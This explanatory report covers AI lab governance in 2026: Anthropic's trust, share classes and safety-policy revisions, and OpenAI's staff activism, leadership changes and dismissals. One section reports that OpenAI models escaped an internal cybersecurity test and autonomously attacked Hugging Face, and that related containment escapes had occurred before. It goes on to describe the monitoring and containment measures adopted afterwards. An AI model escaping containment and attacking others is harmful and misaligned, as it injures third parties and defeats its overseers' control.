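The trust was designed to gain control of the board in stages. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, it would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each step depended on time passing or on Anthropic raising a certain amount of money. The board later grew to seven seats, of which the trust fills four.

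The trustees also have a right to advance notice of some major decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to the directors they elected, but does not let them veto the decisions.

#### How shareholders could change it

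Anthropic's lawyers also described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not publish the figure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post that collected the public evidence, argued that outsiders could not tell how independent the trustees were without that figure. If 60% of the votes were enough, a few large investors and the founders could probably remove the trust whenever they disagreed with it, whereas a 95% threshold would require almost all shareholders to agree.

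The lawyers also noted in the post that the trust agreement could be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Humanity, the intended beneficiary, has no representative in court to enforce it.

In early October 2026, loops found that the certificate of incorporation, Anthropic's basic legal charter, gave shareholders no way to override the trust and required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into an ordinary one. Loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Outsiders had waited three years to read that agreement, which defines the company's main safeguard. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic published it on 26 October as an exhibit to its share filing, along with the agreement among its founders.

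### A tied vote before the listing

The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. About five weeks later another of the trust's appointees resigned. By 7 October the trust had not filled the seat, so the board had six directors.

- The trust had elected Narasimhan, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and probably Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Loops inferred Liddell's place by elimination.
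- Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who represented the investors holding preferred shares.

If the trust's three appointees wanted to halt the release of a model that might help people build biological weapons, and the other three directors wanted to go ahead, Dario Amodei would decide. The certificate in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

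How much difference his casting vote makes depends on what the directors are voting on, because a tied motion ordinarily fails.

| Motion | Vote | Result if a tied motion fails | Result if Amodei breaks the tie for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the release | 3 to 3 | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
| Approve the release | 3 to 3 | Model stays back | Release goes ahead |

The tie-break matters most when a release needs the board's approval. Three cautious directors could ordinarily block the release by refusing to agree, but Amodei could use his casting vote to override them. He could equally use it to hold the model back with the support of only two other directors.

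The exception for conflicts of interest would probably not stop him from voting. Nearly every release affects the value of his shares, so if owning them disqualified him, the tie-break could rarely be used.

A fourth trust appointee who agreed with the other three would have made the vote four to three for halting, with no tie to break. The trustees could have filled that seat at any time, but they left it empty for more than four months, which weakened them more than anything the founders did. The company adopted a new certificate when it listed on the stock exchange, so the tie-break may not apply to the listed company. The trust kept its right to four of the seven seats.

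### What the share prospectus changed

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* then reported that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders had split their holdings almost evenly, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that their seven modest stakes would give them limited influence once the public could buy shares.

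In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, which it modelled on the data company Palantir's, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out the result. An amendment on 2 November left the governance terms unchanged, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
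|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |

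Class F gives the founders 50.1% of the vote, which lets them win any ordinary shareholder vote and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. They can't use it to elect or remove the four directors whom the trust chooses.

#### How few people control Class F

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. Each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. A majority of the founders decides the Class F vote, so four people with less than 6% of the company can control its general shareholder votes.

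The founders keep this control when they sell or give away shares. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculated that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. Rijo found in the exhibits that two charities with Anthropic shares have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, Class F votes split in the same proportions as Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlock over a proposal that 70% of Class A votes support, Class F also splits 70 to 30, and the proposal passes with 70% of the total. Because a deadlock leaves the decision to the other shareholders, the seven founders have a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

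Class F keeps its full 50.1% until fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days, and then it disappears. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the voting rule as a majority of the continuing founders. If four founders left, two of the remaining three, possibly the Amodei siblings, could control the votes.

Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing omits Mann from the group, although the company said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

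#### After the founders

When Class F ends, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Investors would then need several annual elections to replace the directors they are entitled to choose, and the trust would still elect a majority. Even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission came to hold the trust's share, the public benefit provisions would still bind the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

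### Founders and employees against the trust

The founders' strongest means of opposing the trust depends on support from Anthropic's staff. If, after the listing, the trust's four directors voted to hold back a model for two months and the founders thought the delay was a serious mistake, the founders' three directors would lose the board vote four to three. If the founders then proposed a shareholder resolution, they would win with at least 50.1% of the vote, but the four directors would keep their seats because only the trust can remove them.

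The founders would have to change or end the trust's powers, and the employees' Class E shares could affect whether they succeed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If employees had 1,000 Class E votes and the founders won 600 of them, for example, that would be enough for a simple majority but 67 votes short of two-thirds and 250 short of 85%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the certificate and the trust agreement set the actual requirement. Stokel-Walker describes changing the structure as very difficult and dependent on substantial agreement among several parties, so the founders probably need much more than a bare majority of the staff.

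A high voting threshold would not necessarily protect the trust in a crisis. About 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, and support on that scale would satisfy almost any voting rule. Anthropic's staff could achieve much the same result by voting, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did.

Employees may also refuse to help remove the trust. A founder who wanted to remove it to release a dangerous model would have to ask the people who had tested the model for support. But Class E holders work for managers whom the founders appoint, and they lose their voting stock if they join a competitor, so a researcher who leaves for another lab in protest can no longer vote against the founders. The founders' exclusion from Class E matters less than it seems, since they can campaign among thousands of people who depend on them for promotion.

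The trust has an advantage in a short dispute with the founders. A two-month delay could be over before they had organised a vote, and organising it would lose them a great deal of goodwill. A vote would be a much greater threat to the trust if it opposed the founders for a year.

### Who decides on a dangerous model

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The company was less clear about who must act if a model behaves this way. Frazier found no rule that explicitly requires the decision on how to respond to go to the board. Popular AI, a commentary site, notes that Anthropic expressly denied the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trust influences models mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

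A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as more powerful, with the ability to stop company decisions. Both accounts can be right, because the safety policy gives the trustees a veto when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the danger that rivals' models already pose. That veto comes from the policy, not from their share. To stop an ordinary release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

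The board has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic filed. The trust probably chose both directors, and their seats on the committee give the trust's side good access to information. The committee's public description does not mention a power like that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release that passes the company's own thresholds.

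Below the board, founders have made the main decisions. Under the 2024 version of the safety policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversaw the policy, decided whether a model was safe to train further or release. They had to tell the board and the trust their decision before going ahead, but did not need consent from either. Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as responsible scaling officer that year. Both men, like Amodei, are among the seven owners of Class F.

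Because the trust alone elects most of Anthropic's directors, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule requiring an independent nominating committee. KSL reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on that committee. The trust still chooses the directors for its four seats, but a power meant to be independent of the founders has given them a role in recruiting directors.

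### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If the company learned to build more capable models faster than it could put the safeguards in place, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy made no exception for ordinary competition. Anthropic said it might loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and in consultation with governments.

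The exception widened over the next two and a half years.

| Version | When Anthropic could relax the safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor |
| October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | No fixed duty to pause alone; a delay depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead |

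The rules did affect a release before Anthropic changed them. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, including filters against biological weapons questions and tighter security for the model's weights, although it had not established that the model needed them. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

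#### The rewrite of February 2026

The third version of the safety policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards became recommendations for the industry. According to Time magazine, the company now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to publishing a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside reviews in some cases.

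Anthropic gave several reasons besides competition. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made a rule based on thresholds hard to apply. It had hoped governments would turn voluntary promises into law, but they had not. It also thought one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without national help. Kaplan told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

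Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust, whose agreement was not required. The trust's appointees did not gain a board majority until seven weeks later. The founders who ran the company therefore needed the directors' support, but nobody had ensured that the board would have an independent majority when the most important safety promise came up for revision.

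Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed limits, danger could rise in small steps, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Another objection is that the original promise was valuable because it bound Anthropic in a race, which it no longer does if the company may keep going whenever rivals do.

Anthropic can reasonably answer that keeping the promise on paper would have misled the public if its leaders had already decided not to pause alone, and that the new reports give outsiders more to examine. This is a better defence of being honest about the change than of the change itself, because Anthropic does not show that a pause by one leading lab would have no effect on regulators or rivals. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic says the industry must act together to slow frontier development.

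### A customer tests two limits

The same week it relaxed its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to loosen two limits on the US military's use of Claude. The limits ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In 2025 the company had won a defence department contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted permission for any lawful use, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

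Dario Amodei said in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could assemble scattered, lawfully obtained data into a picture of a person's life. The department replied that it had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. The second point has some merit, since elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for military policy. But a supplier may still decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks unsafe.

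About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. After the deadline passed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued in March, telling the court that the label could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Both decisions were interim, and a further ruling followed in August. The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier and do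 not oblige Anthropic to keep its limits, which its leaders could drop at any time.

This is the clearest case of Anthropic keeping a commitment when it knew that doing so would hurt the company. The commitment concerned permitted uses rather than testing or pausing, and Anthropic did not need the trust or a special class of shares to keep it. The chief executive refused, and the company supported him. An executive with less secure support might have given in, though investors could also see that the refusal made Anthropic popular with many customers and recruits.

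The refusal seems inconsistent with the argument for the new safety policy. If pausing alone is pointless because rivals will carry on, refusing a military contract alone might seem pointless too, since other labs were ready to supply the department. Anthropic may have thought it was responsible for what its own product did, regardless of what others sold. Losing one customer, even one intent on retaliating, was also less damaging than a pause, because Anthropic could still build the next model instead of falling behind its rivals.

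### Seven people and the mission

In its filing, Anthropic justified the founders' votes by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The best argument for these votes is that they limit the power shareholders would otherwise have over a listed company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Its directors might have thought Elon Musk unsuited to run it, but he offered so much money that their duty to shareholders left them little choice but to accept. With Class F, investors can't accept such an offer over the founders' objection, nor can they elect three directors who would persistently attack the cost of safety work.

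The defence dispute supports this argument. Had ordinary shareholders controlled Anthropic in February, some would surely have demanded a settlement before the company lost billions. Founder control at Anthropic is also less personal than at Meta, because four people have to agree and the trust elects most of the board. The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth only slightly weaken their financial motive to rush. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, each founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion, leaving each with more than $4 billion after the donations.

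The opposing argument is that the structure protects the founders' judgement, so it protects safety only while that judgement is good. The founders run the company, propose changes to its safety policy, supply much of the information directors and trustees receive, and can seek employees' help to overrule the trust. Seven people who left one lab as a group and have worked together since are likely to share blind spots. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley can sincerely believe they are working for humanity while in an echo chamber. She said the real test comes when the public benefit is costly.

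Measuring that benefit is also largely up to Anthropic. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals it chose itself and closes with a commentary by the trust. Anthropic intends to publish such a report every year, more often than Delaware law requires, and Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Anthropic can assess itself honestly, but only the trust has both a duty to question the assessment and the power to replace directors over it.

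The record so far fits the second argument somewhat better. The founders resisted a customer to defend a limit they believed in, but they loosened their own promise once they no longer believed in it. Investors in control might well have handled the first case worse. In the second, a trust with a real veto could have made the founders keep the promise, or at least argue for the change to people who were free to refuse it. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 over what he saw as irresponsible conduct, and Anthropic gave outside evaluators access similar to an employee's the next month, but neither event altered who could change the policy.

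Class F also gives no protection from companies that supply money and chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts. A long pause would reduce revenue while Anthropic still had bills to pay, so Google could pressure the founders without casting a vote.

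Anthropic may soon face another hard decision. In the November amendment, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger additional safety requirements. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the same acceleration, with AI helping to build better AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

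## Summer 2026: OpenAI staff press their leaders

OpenAI's employees have no vote on its releases, safety rules or lobbying, but between May and September 2026 some of them tried to change the company's conduct. They questioned executives, donated to a political group that opposed the one associated with OpenAI's president, and signed a public statement about the pace of AI development.

### Brockman's donations to Leading the Future

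Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in 2025 and campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were to give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million.

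The group's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. OpenAI's safety researchers had a particular reason to mind that their president was helping to pay for the campaign against him. Management can rewrite OpenAI's safety framework, so a law is one of the few ways to make the company's promises binding.

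#### What staff asked for

Employees took their concerns to OpenAI's global affairs team in the spring. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed its head, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, according to an employee quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Staff were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

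Management responded on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans' support was personal, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also said that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one).

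The statement gave staff the clarification they had asked for. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about the group. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that employees could now show the post to congressional staff. But the post did not commit Brockman to stop donating, and OpenAI did not mention that Lehane had advised on creating the group.

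But Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, had told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement.

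Federal filings list the donations to the super PAC under the Brockmans' names, so Leamer may have been loosely counting their money as OpenAI's. If so, he made a mistake common in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, wrote that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. Lovely quotes Kasten in the newsletter Obsolete and argues that the denials were aimed mainly at OpenAI's own employees and that almost no one else believed them.

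#### The second $25 million

Ten days after the blog post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had "become so much of a distraction for people here". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes a longer version of the message, in which he said he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and The New York Times revealed it on 30 September.

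This is unusually good evidence of staff influence, because the person who made the decision named his colleagues' unhappiness at the time, in a message to them. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a victory.

Staff pressure probably turned a late second payment into a cancelled one, but something else may have caused the initial delay. In February, Leading the Future had told the Times that it expected the payment in the first quarter of 2026, which ended weeks before the meeting with Lehane. Brockman also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and growing public hostility to AI had made the group an awkward ally. But the open letter in which about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the group's money came in September, too late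 to have influenced Brockman in June.

#### Paying for the other side

Some employees also donated to political groups. The Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, launched in June as a $5 million project of technology workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By mid-July seven OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that $200,000 of this came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. He gave the same amount to another super PAC that supported Bores. Three alignment researchers, including Wolfe, gave the Guardrails Alliance $5,000 each.

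The total is therefore a poor guide to how many employees objected. It also did little to narrow the funding gap between the Guardrails Alliance, which had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, and Leading the Future, which had raised about 100 times as much. In Bores's own race, though, groups that favoured safeguards outspent Leading the Future, spending more than $19 million to support him while it spent about $8.2 million to oppose him. He narrowly lost the June primary.

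Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic, workers and executives supported the same side.

Leading the Future denies that it wants to prevent all regulation, saying it supports federal rules and opposes policies that would stifle innovation. That view can be sincere, since following 50 different state laws is a real problem for a company. It was also convenient in 2025, when the group campaigned for federal law to override state AI laws and Congress had not passed a federal safety law to replace them. The group spent millions against the sponsor of the RAISE Act and later endorsed the act.

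Brockman's decision did little to weaken the group. It kept the first $25 million and reported $34 million in cash across its network in the autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Brockman remained OpenAI's president. The company itself was reportedly still campaigning through outside groups, backing a new organisation that would work with local politicians to prevent bans on building data centres.

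### The response to the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and carried out the attack, and Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

OpenAI released details slowly. On 23 July, Brockman avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after finishing its review. Hugging Face then published a 23-page account, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. Fortune (2026) reported that by then, security researchers and executives across the industry were pressing OpenAI to share more.

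Lovely thinks OpenAI might have tried to hide the attack from the public, but was relatively open about it because secrecy would have turned scarce researchers against the company. That is plausible but hard to test. OpenAI also had a simpler reason to confess. The victim had already gone public and was investigating, so someone else might have named OpenAI first.

#### What changed in testing

Management changed how OpenAI trains and tests models. Besides the August pause in reinforcement learning, the company's technical report lists tighter network controls across its research systems, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

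For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before more of the company's staff can use it. Lehane (2026) announced the evaluation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, along with monitoring of everything a model does during a task. The evaluation applies before any public release, the stage at which the breach happened. Lehane did not say who decides whether a model passes or whether an executive can waive the result.

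None of these changes kept Astra from users for long, and they are poor evidence of staff pressure. The breach was reason enough to tighten security, and OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. In June, the staff who investigated the early warning signs advised against stopping the evaluation. OpenAI's new rules on when to escalate a concern seem to address that mistake, which was not a case of managers ignoring their researchers.

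Employees had more visible influence on what outsiders asked. One anonymously told Time magazine that the breach felt like a big warning shot externally, "but internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this on 9 September in a letter published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), and asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. He gave the company until 24 September to respond.

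### The head of safety leaves

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in early July that he was leaving. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and become head three years later, when his predecessor left to help found a start-up. His departure followed a reorganisation that combined safety and research, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarises a Wired report.

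Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams now report to her. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

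Chen's argument has some force. A safety team that first sees a finished model a week before launch, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, can do little except object. Researchers who join at the start of training can change how the company builds the model. But the person who oversees the safety tests is also responsible for research, and may find it harder to tell colleagues that their model has failed. Chen also assumed that safety work had to keep up with the faster schedule, and did not suggest slowing it down.

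Heidecke's departure does not show that he objected to any of this. Nobody has published a protest by him or a condition he set for staying. He gave notice before the public knew of the attack on Hugging Face, so the later outcry cannot explain his decision to leave. The reorganisation may have left him with a smaller job, or he may have wanted to do something else after five years. Under the new arrangement, Jain still spoke plainly about GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

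### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that automated development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

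The statement reached 1,171 signatures. The organisers give only a combined total for all the companies, so the statement cannot show what share of OpenAI's staff agreed. Some of OpenAI's research leaders signed it.

| Company | Senior signatories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann |
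| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, vice president for AI research |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

With these people among the signatories, the statement was hardly a revolt against management. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Altman had said in a podcast interview the day before that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt. The headline of CNN's article, which ABC7 carried as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), goes further than the request. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, so even someone who thought the current pace was fine could have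 signed.

#### Asking for brakes and using them

Suppose two labs are each six months from a model that could do most AI research by itself. If one stops for six months and the other carries on, the world gets the model at about the same time, and the lab that stopped loses customers and researchers. If both stop, society gains six months. But neither has much reason to stop unless it can check that the other has stopped too, and outsiders cannot easily tell a secret training run from ordinary use of a data centre. The labs would need ways to verify a pause, a measure of how fast AI is speeding up research, and an agreed rule for when to restart. Some competitors are in other countries, so companies cannot build all of this by themselves.

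Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made the same point in a comment on the statement. He described a "deadly race" in which no one was willing to stop alone, and concluded that the labs had to coordinate.

A lab would need none of these tools to keep a promise to slow down on its own. It could start immediately, and outsiders could notice if it didn't. The signatories made no such promise, so neither they nor their employers can be held to one. Amodei, Pachocki and Chen have enough authority to slow their own companies' research, or at least to argue for that as senior leaders, yet they asked for something that depends on governments. The statement does not oblige them to do anything if the US government does not act.

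Schulman signed but wanted labs to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, later objected to a coordinated slowdown because he thought each lab could set a safe pace alone. The request would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which resulted from weak isolation during a test. Slower frontier development would give engineers more time to fix such weaknesses but would not require them to.

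OpenAI came closer to a unilateral promise in September, when Lehane wrote that the company would "slow or stop" developing or deploying systems if it could not sufficiently safeguard them and going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. This sounds stronger than the July statement, but he added that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required it.

### Altman's pledge on outside evaluators

In September Altman made a pledge about the independent organisations that test a lab's models. The pledge's value depended on the agreements that followed in the autumn, especially on what evaluators could see and publish.

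OpenAI had already been fairly generous with access. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it use the finished version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its public post. A company has fair reasons to remove trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, but a right of approval also lets it remove an embarrassing conclusion, and readers can't tell whether it did.

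Altman was under political pressure on this subject that month. In his letter, Blumenthal accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, could see for their audit. Many of OpenAI's safety researchers presumably wanted stronger outside checks too. But there is no message from Altman like the one in which Brockman gave the staff's wishes as his reason.

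### How far staff moved the company

OpenAI's shift on legislation is the hardest case to judge. Within weeks of employees' complaints in the spring, it dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. On 9 September it endorsed four more bills in California, including one to create a system of independent safety assessors and one to regulate AI auditors.

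*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other OpenAI employees said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that staff debated policy a great deal, but said the company's positions depended in the end on "what we're seeing in our own technology". Lehane gave the same reason for the California endorsements, saying OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills after a recent jump in capabilities.

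That explanation fits California better than Illinois. By September, OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber capability Critical and had seen its models attack another company. Neither had happened by the spring, when OpenAI changed its position in Illinois soon after staff objected. The California endorsements also required little of OpenAI, because the legislature had already passed all four bills. OpenAI could still influence whether the governor signed them, but it had missed the chance to help write them.

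Even people who dislike the researchers' influence believe it is real. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, and an investor in the company said that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best scientists. Pay packages for a few of these researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests they would be hard to replace.

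But executives had their own reasons to change course. Sources close to the companies told Curi that some regulation had come to look inevitable, so the labs were trying to shape the rules in their favour instead of simply resisting them. If so, employees who wanted OpenAI to support a bill were pushing in a direction its lobbyists already had some reason to take.

The employees did best when they wanted something specific that one executive could grant with little effect on the business. Brockman could keep his $25 million and Kwon could publish a blog post without delaying a model. Examples of staff pressure changing a release in these months are much harder to find. The closest is the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Jain's team raised its concerns as part of its job, through the company's own process. That September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board, which put a safety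 researcher closer to release decisions, though nobody has shown that staff asked for it.

OpenAI also set limits on dissent. In early October it fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

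## Autumn 2026: dismissals, resignations and the argument over staying

The researchers OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Around the same time, an Anthropic researcher and the person who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports resigned and criticised their employers. Both companies also let outside evaluators into their offices that autumn, so people worried about AI could examine a lab without working for it.

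### The three dismissals

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access for six days after the breach. METR published its findings in late August. On 1 September, The Information reported concerns that people could not monitor Astra well enough. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in the week of 28 September, and The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Korbak later wrote that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

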